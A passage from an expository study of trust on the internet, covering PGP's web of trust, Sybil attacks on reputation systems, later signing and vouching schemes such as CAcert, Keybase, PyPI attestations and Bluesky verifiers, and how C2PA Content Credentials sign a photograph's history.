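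The data support Likonen on the main point. Ulrich and colleagues concluded that the web was probably quite effective within small neighbourhoods, especially for people who signed keys often. In the largest group, two keys with a common neighbour were connected nearly half the time, as one would expect among people who know each other, and users need to know signers to rate them sensibly. Software projects such as Debian, whose developers meet in person, fit this description. Likonen's defence does not extend to strangers, though. In 1994 William Stallings, quoted in the *Cyphernomicon*, had already objected that a purely personal web "limits your universe of correspondents", since Zimmermann and a few other well-known people could not sign everyone's key.

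Low demand is a stronger argument against the critics. *The Value of User-Visible Internet Cryptography*, a 2013 paper, concludes that signed email has no real value unless users have good reason to fear forgery and have had a chance to confirm the certificates, ideally face to face. Most people sending ordinary messages meet neither condition. The survey evidence is thin but points the same way. *Secure Email* (2021) surveyed 50 people and found that most of their email was neither encrypted nor signed, even though many of them were students or staff of IT organisations. Another survey, *Email Encryption*, found that poor usability was only part of the reason people did not encrypt.

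S/MIME, a rival standard for signing and encrypting email, provides a rough test of whether the web of trust held PGP back. It relies on certificate authorities, so its users don't need introducers, ratings or key-signing parties. If the web of trust had been the main obstacle to encrypted email, S/MIME should have flourished. But *27 Years and 81 Million Opportunities Later* (2022), a study of both standards at one university, opens with the common belief that email encryption as a whole has remained a niche tool. That is a reason to doubt that a different trust model would have made PGP popular. It does not show that demand was the problem, because S/MIME was also awkward to use. Importing a certificate into an email program took eight or nine steps, according to the 2013 paper. These figures would look the same whether people saw little point in encryption or could not get it to work.

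Low demand for encryption is a less convincing reason why PGP users stayed out of the web. Most of them had presumably wanted encryption at some point, since their keys were already on the servers, yet about 85% of the usable keys had no connection to anyone else's. Low demand may have had an indirect effect, because people who rarely receive encrypted messages have little reason to spend time checking passports so they can sign keys. The lack of reward for signers fits the unreturned signatures best, but embarrassment, concern for privacy and ignorance of how the web worked would also produce missing signatures. Distinguishing these causes would have required asking the owners of the unsigned keys why they never signed anyone else's, not just counting keys.

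Halpin considers decentralised key management an open research problem in both usability and cryptography. Users could avoid the difficulty by letting someone else manage their keys, but Halpin points out that this goes against the decentralisation and user control that many developers still support PGP for.

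## Why reputation among strangers is easy to fake

If the web of trust had grown to include everyone, Tom, the reader abroad, could have confirmed that the flood picture came from Ana. He would still not know whether to believe her caption, because that depends on her record, which a stranger has no direct way of learning.

A reputation system offers a substitute. It collects people's ratings of one another, or records of their past dealings, and a program turns these into a score for each person. Loiseau's lecture course *Network Economics* (2016) gives two reasons to use such a system. The score tells newcomers how able and reliable somebody is, and it discourages cheating, because a cheat loses future business. Tom would only have to look up Ana's score, without knowing or rating anyone himself. PGP never offered strangers that convenience. But a program that relies on information from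 strangers cannot easily detect whether many accounts belong to the same person.

### One person, many accounts

In a Sybil attack, someone creates many false identities to gain influence in a system that counts identities. The term comes from John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), a paper about peer-to-peer networks, in which computers share work without a central operator. Such networks often give the same job to several computers so that one bad machine cannot spoil the result. This precaution fails if those computers are really one machine using several names.

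The attack requires that identities be easy to create, that the system give weight to the number of identities or the links among them, and that nobody certify that each identity belongs to a separate person. Identities are usually easy to create. In Douceur's model, an identity can be the hash of a public key, and anyone can generate as many keys as they like. Under these conditions, one person can acquire almost any amount of weight. If Tom's program accepts the majority opinion among Ana's reviewers, and 500 honest people have reviewed her, someone with 501 accounts can determine the result.

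A designer can try to make extra identities hard to create. Douceur considered tests that one machine should not be able to pass for two identities at once, such as a puzzle that takes a lot of computing. But an attacker whose machine is 200 times as powerful as the weakest honest one can still pass as 200 people. The system also has to test everyone at the same moment, or the attacker can solve one puzzle under one name and then the next under another.

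Letting members vouch for newcomers, as PGP users do, gives attackers more ways to create fake identities. If a system admits anyone vouched for by three members, three colluding attackers can vouch for any number of invented people. A single attacker with four times the minimum resources can do the same after getting in under three names. If members test newcomers at different times, even a weak attacker can approach 900 honest members three at a time, under a new name each time, and end up with 300 identities.

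Douceur concluded that a system without an identification authority is safe only if everyone has nearly equal resources, all the tests happen at once, and each identity must be vouched for by more participants than there are attackers. He proved what goes wrong when these conditions fail, but the claim that no large system can meet them is a judgement. It is a fair one, since a data centre has vastly more computing power than a laptop. A more important limit is that the model starts with a computer that has no existing contacts, whereas Nora, the picture editor, already knows Omar.

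Some systems also depend implicitly on an authority. One storage network that Douceur examined identified computers partly by their internet addresses, so its protection came from the organisation that allocates addresses. A planned change to the addressing system would have removed that protection.

### Scores that treat everyone alike

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, asked which scoring formulas can withstand false identities. They treated the ratings as a network in which each identity is a point and each rating is an arrow with a number on it. A reputation function takes the network and returns a score for every identity. It is symmetric if swapping two identities' names swaps their scores and changes nothing else. It is value-sybilproof if no one can get a higher score by adding identities, and rank-sybilproof if no one can get a higher rank that way.

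A reputation function is symmetric if it ranks people only by the pattern of trust links between them. Researchers have proved that no symmetric function can prevent people from improving their rank by creating fake identities, except useless ones that rank everybody equally. According to Loiseau, this holds even if the attacker may add only one identity.

The main idea of the proof is to copy the network. Suppose a website ranks ten photographers, with Ana first and Mallory last. Mallory creates ten false accounts and copies all the ratings onto them, so if Ben gave Ana five stars, the false Ben gives the false Ana five stars. The network now has two identical halves. A symmetric function ignores names, so it must give the false Ana the same score as the real Ana, and Mallory now controls an account tied for first place. This argument applies to any symmetric formula, so a cleverer way of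 averaging the ratings will not help.

Attackers often need far fewer accounts. PageRank, the formula that made Google's search engine famous, imagines a surfer who follows links at random and, typically with a 15% chance at each step, jumps to a random page instead. A page's score is the share of time the surfer spends there. Hopcroft and Sheldon (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time*, describe how a page can raise its own score by linking only to a partner page that links straight back. The surfer then bounces between the two until the next jump, so each arrival produces on average

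1 / (1 − 0.85²) ≈ 3.6

visits instead of one. A single false page is enough.

The copying trick fails if scores start from a chosen account. Suppose the program measures how much trust reaches each person from Nora. Mallory can still copy the network, but no arrow leads from Nora's half to the copy, so the false Ana scores zero. Cheng and Friedman showed that such functions can be sybilproof. The conditions are roughly that lengthening a chain never increases the trust it delivers, adding a chain never reduces trust, and splitting one chain among several identities does not create more. Loiseau gives the example of PathRank, which uses only the best chain to each person and is both value- and rank-sybilproof.

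### Advogato's flow of trust

In 1999, the programmer Raph Levien put a trust metric into practice on his website Advogato, where free-software developers certified one another as apprentices, journeyers or masters. The metric started from a few accounts that Levien had picked by hand, called the seed, and let a limited amount of trust flow from them through the network.

Every account has a capacity, which decreases with distance from the seed. An account uses one unit of capacity to be accepted and can pass the rest to the accounts it has certified. The program looks for the arrangement that uses the most units, which mathematicians call a maximum flow.

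Suppose the photo agency runs such a site with Nora as the only seed. Priya has made a mistake and certified Mallory.

| Account | Steps from Nora | Capacity | Has certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 0 | 9 | Omar, Priya |
| Omar | 1 | 4 | Ana, Ben |
| Priya | 1 | 4 | Luis, Mallory |
| Ana | 2 | 2 | Chloe |
| Ben, Luis | 2 | 2 each | nobody |
| Mallory | 2 | 2 | 1,000 invented accounts |
| Chloe, each invented account | 3 | 1 each | nobody |

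Nora uses one unit and passes four each to Omar and Priya. Omar uses one, sends two to Ana and sends one to Ben. Ana uses one and passes the other to Chloe. Priya uses one, sends one to Luis and sends two to Mallory. Mallory uses one and has one left for her thousand invented accounts. The site accepts all seven honest people, Mallory and one invented account, and it would still accept only one invented account if Mallory created a million more.

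If Priya is careless enough to certify the thousand accounts herself, she still has only three units to pass on, so at most three of Mallory's accounts get in. In general, the number of false accounts accepted cannot exceed the sum of

(capacity − 1)

over the honest accounts that have certified at least one of them. If Omar makes the same mistake as Priya, the limit rises from three to six. Every unit that reaches a false account has to pass through an honest account that certified one, and nothing Mallory builds on the far side can widen that opening.

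The limit can exclude honest users. Mallory's accounts compete with Luis for Priya's three units, and the program may accept three of those accounts and leave him out. A good photographer whom nobody on the site has certified gets no units. A mistake near the seed can also let in more false accounts. If Nora herself certified them, up to eight could get in.

Defences based on social networks also depend on fake identities getting few links from honest people. *Exploring the design space of social network-based Sybil defenses* explains the usual reasoning: an attacker can invent any number of identities but not any number of friendships with real users, because people are unlikely to accept an invitation from someone they don't recognise. That reasoning fails where people accept invitations out of curiosity. According to *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*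 (2026), SybilGuard and SybilRank, two methods that search social networks for suspicious regions, also assume that honest users are well connected to each other. Attacks at the edge of the network defeat methods of this type. These methods would have worked poorly on the PGP web of 2009, where most keys were in small, separate groups.

### Scoring one person at a time

Flow calculations are still in use, but how well they protect against faked reputation depends on how a system applies them. *Anduin* (2026), a reputation system for marketplaces of AI agents, calculates a separate maximum flow from the buyer to each seller the buyer is considering. A seller's score cannot exceed the total weight of the buyer's own dealings with sellers it already knows, and an attacker cannot alter those records. However, sellers who reach this limit tie, so the system cannot rank them.

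Calculating each account's score separately also lets false accounts reuse the same trust. If three units of trust can reach Mallory's accounts, a thousand of those accounts can each score three. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) point out in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* that an attacker may gain without limit by combining many modest scores, even though no single score is too high. Advogato avoids this because all its accounts draw on one flow at the same time.

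Stannat and colleagues describe maximum-flow scoring as rank-sybilproof, but Loiseau says it is only value-sybilproof. A small example supports Loiseau. Suppose Tom gives Mallory two units of trust and Ana one, and Mallory gives Ana two. Ana's score is three and Mallory's is two. Mallory then opens a second account, which nobody trusts, and moves her rating of Ana there. Ana's score drops to one, so Mallory outranks her even though Mallory's own score is still two.

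### EigenTrust and its pre-trusted peers

EigenTrust, which Sepandar Kamvar and two colleagues at Stanford published in 2003, was meant to keep fake files out of file-sharing networks. It resembles PageRank. Each peer (a computer in the network) divides its trust among the others according to how satisfactory their files have been, and the program repeats the calculation

t = (1 − a)·Cᵀt + a·p

until the scores settle. Here t is the list of everyone's scores, which add up to 1, and C is the table of how each peer divides its trust. The list p gives a fixed starting share to a few pre-trusted peers, such as the network's founders, and a is the fraction of trust that returns to them in each round.

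Let T be the total score of Mallory's accounts and I the amount of trust that honest peers' ratings send them. If her accounts rate only each other, then T = (1 − a)(T + I), which gives

T = I × (1 − a) / a.

If a is 0.15 and honest peers send Mallory 1% of all trust, her accounts hold about 5.7% in total, whether she has ten or ten million. They hold more than they received from honest peers because they pass trust to one another, as PageRank's paired pages do.

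Without the pre-trusted peers, this protection disappears. If every account got an equal starting share, 900 false accounts in a network with 100 honest ones would begin with 90% of the trust. Hopcroft and Sheldon make the same point about their own score, which counts only whether the random surfer reaches a page before the next restart. False identities cannot raise that score if the surfer always restarts from a fixed set of trusted pages, but if the surfer can restart anywhere, an attacker with enough false pages can push one page's score close to its maximum and every other page's towards zero.

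More pre-trusted users seem to help. *Flow-based reputation* (2012) simulated a related score and found that adding them made it more robust to false identities. But somebody has to choose those users, and Stannat and colleagues say that EigenTrust is not fully distributed for that reason. Traupman, in *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, says that a system must be fully personalised to be sybilproof, which would mean that each user gets scores calculated from their own point of view.

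### Does trust pass along a chain?

People trust each other for particular things, so trusting someone is often no reason to trust the people they trust. Advogato and EigenTrust are both built on the assumption that if Nora trusts Omar and Omar trusts Ana, Nora has a reason to trust Ana. Omar is careful about passports, which makes him a good judge of whose key is whose, but not necessarily a good judge of photographers. Nora learns something from his opinion of Ana only if she has grounds to trust his recommendations of photographers.

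Longer chains have the problem that Finney saw with keys. If Omar recommends Priya, who recommends Ana, Nora has to believe that Omar is good at choosing people who are good at choosing photographers. Morselli, Bhattacharjee and colleagues try to make this assumption explicit in *KeyChains*, a 2006 design for finding PGP keys without central servers. In their simplified model, a certificate states both that a key belongs to a particular person and that the signer trusts that person to certify others, much like the second kind of signature Finney wanted.

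Trust is therefore transitive only in a weak sense. A recommendation from someone with good judgement makes it more likely that Ana is reliable, but Ana does not inherit Nora's trust in Omar. Advogato's metric limits the damage from bad recommendations but does not make good ones more informative. It also cannot stop Ana from writing a false caption under her genuine account after years of honest work.

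### Choosing introducers by hand

PGP largely resists the Sybil attack because, as Ulrich and colleagues pointed out, it ignores signers whom the user has not rated. This answers Douceur's worry about chains of vouchers well, since PGP starts from the user's own acquaintances, while the computer in Douceur's model starts without any. In Cheng and Friedman's terms, each user is the chosen starting point of a private reputation function.

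The protection takes a great deal of work. Ulrich and colleagues call the model "very demanding on the user" and say that nobody could feasibly assess every introducer. If each introducer has signed the keys of 20 freelancers and none overlap, Nora has to assess 50 introducers to cover 1,000 freelancers. Relying on people she knows does help her find a particular John Smith, because she can pick out the one who shares her acquaintances.

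### Openness, automation and resistance to fakes

Cheng and Friedman proved that no reputation formula can fully resist fakes if anyone can create identities and the formula treats all of them alike. Their proof does not support the broader claim, sometimes made, that a reputation system cannot be open to everyone, automatic and resistant to fakes all at once. Anybody could join Advogato, which calculated its results automatically and still limited the number of fakes. It could do this because it did not treat all identities alike. A newcomer needed a certificate from someone whom the seed trusted, either directly or through others.

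Most of the alternatives also put newcomers at a disadvantage. Someone who cheats can return under a new name, which economists call whitewashing. Loiseau notes that an entry fee can prevent this, but honest newcomers have to pay it too. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* recounts an analysis by Friedman and Resnick, who found that when new names are easy to get, members must distrust newcomers, which wastes opportunities for honest dealing. They propose giving each person one free pseudonym that cannot be replaced, which requires someone to make sure that nobody gets two.

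Worst-case results can also be too pessimistic about real networks. *Analysis of the Sybil defense of Duniter-based cryptocurrencies* (Isenmann, 2025) studies currencies that pay their members a kind of basic income and use a web of trust to stop people from claiming it twice. In theory, the rules about who may certify whom cannot in general prevent huge attacks, but they can prevent large ones in a currency with thousands of users. *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) proposes a system with a proven guarantee of correctness under "extremely pessimistic assumptions", so there is no general proof that automatic reputation must fail.

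The main practical question for methods that start from chosen accounts is who chooses them. In PGP, each user chooses, which is safe but doesn't help Tom judge people he has never met. Levien chose Advogato's seed for everyone on the site. C2PA makes a similar choice for its users when it publishes its list of acceptable certificate authorities, though that choice is about identity rather than honesty.

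## Other attempts at signing and vouching, and the ones that lasted

PGP users each had to choose their own starting point and do the vouching themselves. Other projects divided this work differently, so their histories offer a rough test of the explanations for why PGP's web stayed small: difficult software, unrewarded signers, low demand and the two-hop limit. If unrewarded work was the main problem, schemes that rewarded people for it, or did it for them, should have fared better.

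### The "Oh, yeah?" button and signed labels

Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, wanted browsers to have a button marked "Oh, yeah?". It appears under "global proof" in *Web design choices*, the slides for a December 1995 talk from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the standards body he directed. He explained the idea in a July 1996 interview, reprinted in Technology Review's *Click "Oh yeah?"* (2005). A reader who doubted a page would click the button, and the browser would have the server show who had written it, for example by comparing digital signatures. The server would then give reasons to believe the page or not. Someone looking at the flood photograph could have learned in one click that the newspaper had signed it.

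The consortium was already working on a format for such statements. PICS (Platform for Internet Content Selection) let a rating service attach machine-readable labels to web pages. According to W3C's *World Wide Web Consortium Issues PICSRules and DSig1.0 Proposed Recommendations* (1997), its original purpose was to help parents and teachers control what children could see. An addition called DSig 1.0 let a rating service sign its labels, so that users could check who had issued a label and whether anyone had changed it. A slide in Dietl's *DSig* summarizes the model as "Signer believes Statement about Resource". The signer could also attach a checksum of the document, which tied the statement to one version of it. Content Credentials have much the same structure.

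The signed labels never became part of ordinary browsing. In April 1998, W3C members were voting on DSig 1.0, while its successor was "awaiting new team member", according to a slide in *Digital Signature Initiative* (Kotok, 1998). By June 1999, the project's home page, *Digital Signature Initiative* (Reagle, 1999), listed the activity as completed and pointed to newer work on signatures for XML, a general data format. Some of the ideas survived in other standards. For instance, the draft *PICS-NG Metadata Model and Label Syntax* (Lassila, 1997) offered an extended form of PICS as the basis for a general way of describing web resources.

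A plausible reason for this failure is that nobody gained by going first. A newspaper that signed its pages would have had almost no readers who could check the signatures, and a browser maker that added the button would have found almost no signed pages. PGP's signers had similarly lacked a reward. Poor usability cannot explain the failure, because no major browser gave ordinary users the button.

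### Thawte's notaries

Thawte, a recognised certificate authority that Mark Shuttleworth founded in South Africa in 1995, gave away certificates for signing and encrypting email and used volunteers called notaries to check members' identities. A member whom enough notaries had checked could become a notary too. On Thawte's form (Thawte, 2008), the notary certified that they had met the applicant face to face and compared the applicant's name with two original photo identity documents. Notaries also had to keep copies of the documents. One notary recalled in *thawte notary data retention* (2009) that they had to keep them for five years.

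This arrangement removed the two-hop limit. If a notary in Cape Town checked Ana's passport, Tom did not need to know the notary, because his email program already accepted Thawte's key. Ana also got a free certificate in her own name. The notaries did much the same work as people at a PGP key-signing party, but anyone whose software accepted Thawte could rely on their checks.

The scheme nevertheless closed on 16 November 2009. In its farewell email, which Hirlimann reproduced, Thawte said it was closing the scheme because compliance standards and technical requirements were growing faster than it could meet them. VeriSign, a larger authority that had bought Thawte in 1999, offered members a free one-year replacement certificate, normally priced at $19.95. Hirlimann pointed out that Thawte's email was not digitally signed, and regretted losing the community more than losing the certificates.

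Few recipients may have checked the signatures. A former notary wrote in *E-mail Certificates* (January 2010), on the blog A nearly impenetrable thicket of geekitude, that he was still using his certificate two months after Thawte had supposedly revoked it, and that nobody had queried it. This is one person's experience, but it fits the view that demand for signed email was low whatever the trust model.

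### CAcert and the browsers' lists

CAcert, a volunteer-run certificate authority, invited Thawte's notaries to join. Its members, called assurers, check one another's identities in person and award points, up to a useful maximum of 100. Notaries who applied before Thawte closed its scheme could bring up to 150 points with them. But their years of passport checks were worth little once the organisation that kept the records had gone, and CAcert later decided to cancel these points, partly because it could not tell which notary had awarded which points.

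CAcert's main difficulty was that browsers did not accept its key. A visitor to a website with a CAcert certificate therefore saw a warning, however carefully the assurers had checked the owner. In 2003 the project asked Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, to add the key to its default list. Mozilla's public record of the request, *CAcert root cert inclusion into browser*, shows that it nearly succeeded. Frank Hecker, who was drafting Mozilla's policy on certificate authorities, approved it in early 2004 and apologised for the delay.

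An engineer who maintained Mozilla's security code then objected that the draft criteria would admit almost anyone who could run the software. He argued that a browser trusts every authority on its list equally, so one careless authority could destroy confidence in them all. CAcert's supporters replied that the commercial authorities were no more careful. One supporter had bought a $15 certificate after showing only that he could receive email at his domain and had a working telephone number. Mozilla settled on a policy that required an independent audit.

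Ian Grigg began the audit of CAcert in early 2006. By June he had found serious problems in the contracts between CAcert, its members and the people who relied on its certificates. A difficult move to new servers that autumn caused more problems. He suspended the audit in December because the project had outgrown its informal management. Mozilla closed the request in 2007, commenting that both sides agreed CAcert was not ready. Grigg resumed work but resigned in June 2009 because the audit was not getting the attention it needed, as he wrote on his page *Audit*.

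By then Grigg considered the web of trust's procedure for checking individuals more or less covered. He rated the remaining work on documentation as easy, on security systems as medium and on disaster recovery as hard. He also thought the software was a poor base for the long term. CAcert failed because it could not show that it was a dependable organisation. Volunteer vouching did not in itself disqualify an authority. StartCom, another small authority, had meanwhile passed an independent audit and entered Mozilla's list, and Hirlimann mentions that it ran a web of trust too.

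Debian, a free operating system, accepted CAcert's key for a time but dropped it from its main certificate store in early 2014. CAcert (2015) announced a separate package that Debian users could install. CAcert also lost its price advantage, because Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority that browsers accept, has given free website certificates since 2015 to anyone who can show control of a domain.

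CAcert is still running. It issued 3,993 certificates in the financial year that ended in June 2025, and now promotes them as a way for members to log in to websites without a password. It has since warned that a year's donations would not cover its costs.

### Keybase's linked accounts

Keybase, which opened in 2014, replaced passport checks with links between keys and social media accounts. Ana would use her private key to sign a statement naming her Twitter account, then post it from that account. Anyone could then confirm that the same person controlled the key and the account. If Tom already followed Ana on Twitter, he could look up her account to find her key, without needing an introducer.

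The links showed that the same person controlled the accounts, but they didn't establish that person's legal identity. An impostor who opened accounts in Ana's name on five sites could link all five to one key, and every check would succeed. Tom was protected only if he already knew which account was hers, or if one account had a long history that would be hard to fake.

This was much easier than attending a key-signing party. Archive Team's *Keybase* reports 407,163 users in August 2019, about nine times the number of keys in the largest connected group of the PGP web in 2009. The comparison favours Keybase, because registering an account takes less effort than exchanging signatures and some users came for its chat and file storage. It still suggests that many people would accept cryptographic keys if someone else handled the awkward parts.

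But Keybase depended on one company, which did not publish its server software. Zoom bought the company in May 2020. In a statement quoted by The Register (2020), Keybase said there were "no specific plans for the Keybase app yet" and that Zoom would decide its future. Development slowed sharply, and Keybase stopped hosting users' websites in March 2023. Archive Team describes the project as in maintenance mode and lists it as endangered.

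### Python packages before and after 2023

The Python Package Index (PyPI), where programmers download Python software, provides the clearest comparison because it tried two kinds of signature on the same sort of files. For years it let developers upload a PGP signature with each package, but it stopped in May 2023. *Removing PGP from PyPI* (Stufft, 2023) reported an audit of the previous three years, in which developers had uploaded about 50,000 signatures made with 1,069 keys. About 30% of the keys were not on any major public keyserver, and nearly half of the rest had expired or lacked valid information linking them to an identity. Only 36% of the keys could support a meaningful check.

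Even that figure overstates how well the web of trust worked. The audit checked whether a key was available, unexpired and attached to a name, but not whether anyone the user knew had vouched for it. A user would still have had to find an introducer for each of the surviving keys. And if every signature had come from a good key, signatures would still have covered only 0.3% of the files uploaded in those years.

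Two other factors may explain part of the low uptake. According to Hillebrand's *Trust Without Ceremonies*, the old network of keyservers had shut down in 2021, which may be why some keys had vanished. A participant in the forum discussion *GPG Signature support removed from PyPI* argued that developers had stayed away because PyPI's administrators had hinted for years that they might drop the feature. However, neither factor gives users a reason to trust the keys that remained.

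In November 2024 PyPI introduced a replacement, the attestation, which is a signed statement about where a package came from. The developer first registers her project's automated publishing job, on a platform such as GitHub, as a "trusted publisher". When the job runs, the platform confirms the job's identity, and a service called Sigstore issues a certificate for a short-lived key. The job signs the package with that key, so the developer does not have to keep one, and PyPI checks the result before accepting it. The attestation ties the file to a source repository, a publishing job and an exact version of the code (PyPI, 2024).

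The attestation for one release of the package "packaging", for example, names the GitHub repository pypa/packaging and the job publish.yml. *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations*, on snarky.ca, describes how a programmer can store these details and compare them with those for later files. If the details change or disappear, someone may have stolen a maintainer's account. The attestation does not show that the code is safe, and it names a repository rather than a person.

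When the feature began, 20 of the 360 most popular packages had attestations, according to the announcement *PyPI now supports digital attestations*. PyPI's annual review reported that 17% of all uploads during 2025 included one, more than fifty times the share that had PGP signatures (PyPI, 2025). *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) found that 40% of sampled packages had an attestation on at least one release. This figure is higher because it counts packages rather than files and because the sample includes only packages that publish new versions regularly.

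Most of these developers probably did not set out to sign anything. Trusted publishing spares them from guarding a password-like token that a thief could use to upload files, and the official Python packaging tool for publishing from GitHub adds the attestation by default. Over 20% of uploads in 2025 came through trusted publishers, so up to 85% of those uploads also had attestations. Many more developers signed once signing came with something they wanted, which is good evidence for the view that PGP's signers lacked a reward.

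The drawback is dependence on a few large companies. LWN, a news site for Linux developers, describes Sigstore as replacing the web of trust with centralised authorities and relying on a handful of providers. Users also have to act on the evidence of a package's origin. Santos-Grueiro studied an optional rule in pnpm, a program that installs packages from npm, the JavaScript package library. The rule rejects a release if its evidence of origin is weaker than that of an earlier release. It blocked the installation of 16 of the 1,000 most popular packages. A single legitimate security fix, which a maintainer had published by hand, caused 14 of these failures.

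The rule could help only if an attacked package had earlier evidence to compare, and just 17.5% did. It was also easy to evade. For 15 of 17 malicious releases that the rule would have flagged, the attackers could have avoided detection by adding their own evidence, since the rule compares the kind of evidence but not whose it is.

### Debian, Bluesky and Vouch

Debian still uses PGP signatures much as Zimmermann intended, among roughly a thousand developers. An applicant has to get existing developers to sign her key, often at a conference, and the project separately judges her work. If it accepts her, the keyring maintainers add her key to an official list. Debian's servers reject any package that isn't signed with a key on the list. People who install Debian never deal with these keys, because their computers check packages using a single archive key that comes with the system.

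The web of trust is therefore only the first step. Signatures from developers establish the applicant's identity, and the official list then determines what she may do. The community is small enough for members to meet, and every signature has an obvious purpose, since nobody can upload without one.

Bluesky, a social network, introduced a similar division of labour to the general public in April 2025. It chose certain organisations as "trusted verifiers". The New York Times, for example, can confirm the accounts of its own journalists. Readers see a blue tick and can look up who granted it. Anyone can publish a confirmation, but Bluesky's app displays a tick only if the confirmation comes from a verifier the company has chosen. If Ana's photo agency were a trusted verifier, Tom could tell her account from an impostor's without knowing anybody at the agency. He would have to accept Bluesky's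 choice of verifiers, and he could not tell from the tick whether her captions were accurate.

Vouch is smaller and concerns conduct instead of identity. Mitchell Hashimoto, creator of the terminal program Ghostty, released it in early 2026, when maintainers of free software were receiving many poor contributions written with AI. Each project keeps a plain list of people who may contribute. Maintainers add newcomers by vouching for them and can block people by denouncing them. One project can consult another's list, so a good record carries over, but this sharing has the same weakness as other recommendations that pass along a chain.

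### Can ordinary follows replace vouching?

Supporters of Nostr, a protocol for social networks without a central operator, think PGP's mistake was to ask users to vouch for each other at all. Nostr users each have a key and sign everything they publish, including the list of accounts they follow. Hillebrand argues that these lists, along with mutes and small payments, show whom people trust without extra work from them. He calls the PGP web of trust a complete failure and claims that Nostr has built the one PGP could not.

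Coracle, a Nostr app, has a simple version of the web of trust. It scores an account by counting how many of the people you follow also follow it, then subtracting a penalty for each one who has muted it. Suppose Tom follows 200 people, of whom 12 follow Ana and two have muted her. If each mute subtracts one point, her score is 10. As with PGP, a thousand fake accounts following Ana would add nothing to her score, because it starts from Tom's own contacts.

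Other services choose the starting accounts for everyone. Nostr.Band, a search service, gives initial trust to accounts with a verified address at a web domain and spreads it using a version of PageRank. According to its documentation, as quoted by Hillebrand, a spammer who gets some of this trust by accident will probably lose it because hardly anyone interacts with spam. But a domain owner can issue addresses to any number of keys, and in standard PageRank, a ring of such accounts that follow only one another keeps its initial share of trust.

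A bigger difficulty is that a follow can mean several things. Tom may follow a photographer because he trusts her, because she is funny, or because she is a notorious liar and he wants to see what she posts next. He may also have followed an impostor by mistake, in which case his follow helps to mislead his friends. Signing a PGP key was a burden, but the signer made a definite claim about whose key it was. Follows are probably more useful for filtering spam and suggesting accounts than for confirming identity, though Hillebrand offers no measurements of either.

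He concedes that new users have no score, that most of the calculations run on a few central services, and that public follow lists expose everyone's contacts. Developers still disagree about whether services should publish general scores or calculate a separate one for each person who asks. A programming competition to promote the first approach ran until April 2026.

### What the survivors share

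The table compares the schemes on three features that might explain which ones lasted: a community with clear boundaries, a concrete gain for the person vouched for, and a starting authority that other people's software already accepts.

| Scheme | Bounded community | Gain for the person vouched for | Accepted starting authority | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W3C signed labels | No | Little | No | Work finished by 1999, little used |
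| Thawte notaries | No | Free certificate in her name | Yes | Closed in 2009 |
| CAcert | Partly | Free certificate, with limited acceptance | No | Running on a small scale |
| Keybase | No | A key that others could find | Only in its own app | Barely maintained |
| PGP signatures on PyPI | No | Little | No | Ended in 2023 |
| PyPI attestations | No | Comes with safer publishing | Yes | Growing |
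| Debian keyring | Yes | Right to upload packages | Yes | In long-term use |
| Bluesky verifiers | No | Visible tick | Yes | Introduced in 2025 |
| Vouch | Yes | Permission to contribute | Yes, each project's maintainers | Introduced in 2026 |
| Nostr follow scores | No | Visibility to others | Varies by app | Experimental |

None of the three features is enough to explain why some schemes lasted. PyPI's attestations spread without a bounded community. Thawte had both a concrete benefit and an accepted authority, but its owner closed it. CAcert has lasted more than twenty years without the browsers' approval, so a scheme can survive without an outside authority, although CAcert's success is modest, at a few thousand certificates a year. Bluesky's verifiers and Vouch are too new to show whether they will last.

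A concrete gain still seems to matter most, and signers get it most reliably when somebody checks for the signature and refuses to proceed without it. Debian and PyPI both used PGP signatures from programmers, who could manage the software. Debian rejected unsigned packages, so every developer obtained a working key. PyPI made signatures optional and did not check the ones it received, so hardly anyone noticed when keys expired.

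Maven Central, the main library of Java packages, has none of the three features, but it requires a PGP signature on every file, and Santos-Grueiro found keys for 99% of the packages sampled there. Developers do not have to vouch for one another's keys, and the records Santos-Grueiro examined do not name the person who uploaded a file. A programmer can use these records to notice that a package's key has changed since the last version, but needs another source to learn whose key it is.

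## How a Content Credential records the history of a file

Python developers began signing packages in large numbers once the publishing software did it for them. Content Credentials similarly automate signing for pictures, sound and video. Ana's camera signs the flood photograph when she takes it, and the photo agency's editing program signs it again when Nora crops it. Neither Ana nor Nora has to handle a key or vouch for anybody.

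### Two projects and one standard

Adobe announced the Content Authenticity Initiative in November 2019, with Twitter and The New York Times as partners. The initiative aimed to let people attach credit and an editing history to their work. Microsoft and the BBC were meanwhile developing Project Origin with Canada's public broadcaster and The New York Times, so that audiences could check whether a news report came from the organisation named on it. In February 2021, companies from both projects founded C2PA to write a single technical standard, and version 1.0 followed that December. By 2026, C2PA counted more than 500 members and over 6,000 affiliates.

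C2PA explains that the designers used established technologies wherever they could because existing software could adopt these more easily. For example, the container for the records comes from the JPEG family of image standards.

Before version 2.0, released in January 2024, the record could name the people and organisations involved. According to the version history in C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), version 2.0 removed identified humans from the core standard and introduced a default list of authorities that certify hardware and software. The signer is now normally a product, such as a camera or an editing program. Version 2.3 appeared in January 2026 and version 2.4 in April.

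### What the camera writes

Ana photographs the flooded street at 14:10 on 14 May 2026 with a camera that supports the standard. The camera first writes several assertions, which are statements about the file. Each has a label that identifies its type.

| Assertion | What it records about the flood photograph |
|---|---|
| c2pa.actions.v2 | The camera created the file by digital capture at 14:10 on 14 May |
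| c2pa.metadata | The camera model and GPS position |
| c2pa.thumbnail.claim | A small copy of the picture |
| c2pa.hash.data | The hash of the image file, and which bytes the hash skips |

Next the camera writes the claim, a short document that names the device or program that produced it, gives this version of the picture a unique identifier, and lists every assertion with its hash. The camera then signs the claim with a private key. The assertions, the claim and the signature make up the manifest, the technical name for a Content Credential.

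The signature protects the picture through a chain of hashes:

A = hash(image)

B = hash(assertion containing A)

S = signature(claim containing B)

If someone alters the picture, A no longer matches it. A forger can replace A with the hash of the altered picture, but this changes the assertion, so B no longer matches. Replacing B changes the claim, so the signature S fails. Only someone with the camera's private key can make a new S that passes as the camera's. The claim also lists the hash of the assertion that contains the GPS position, so nobody can change that undetected either.

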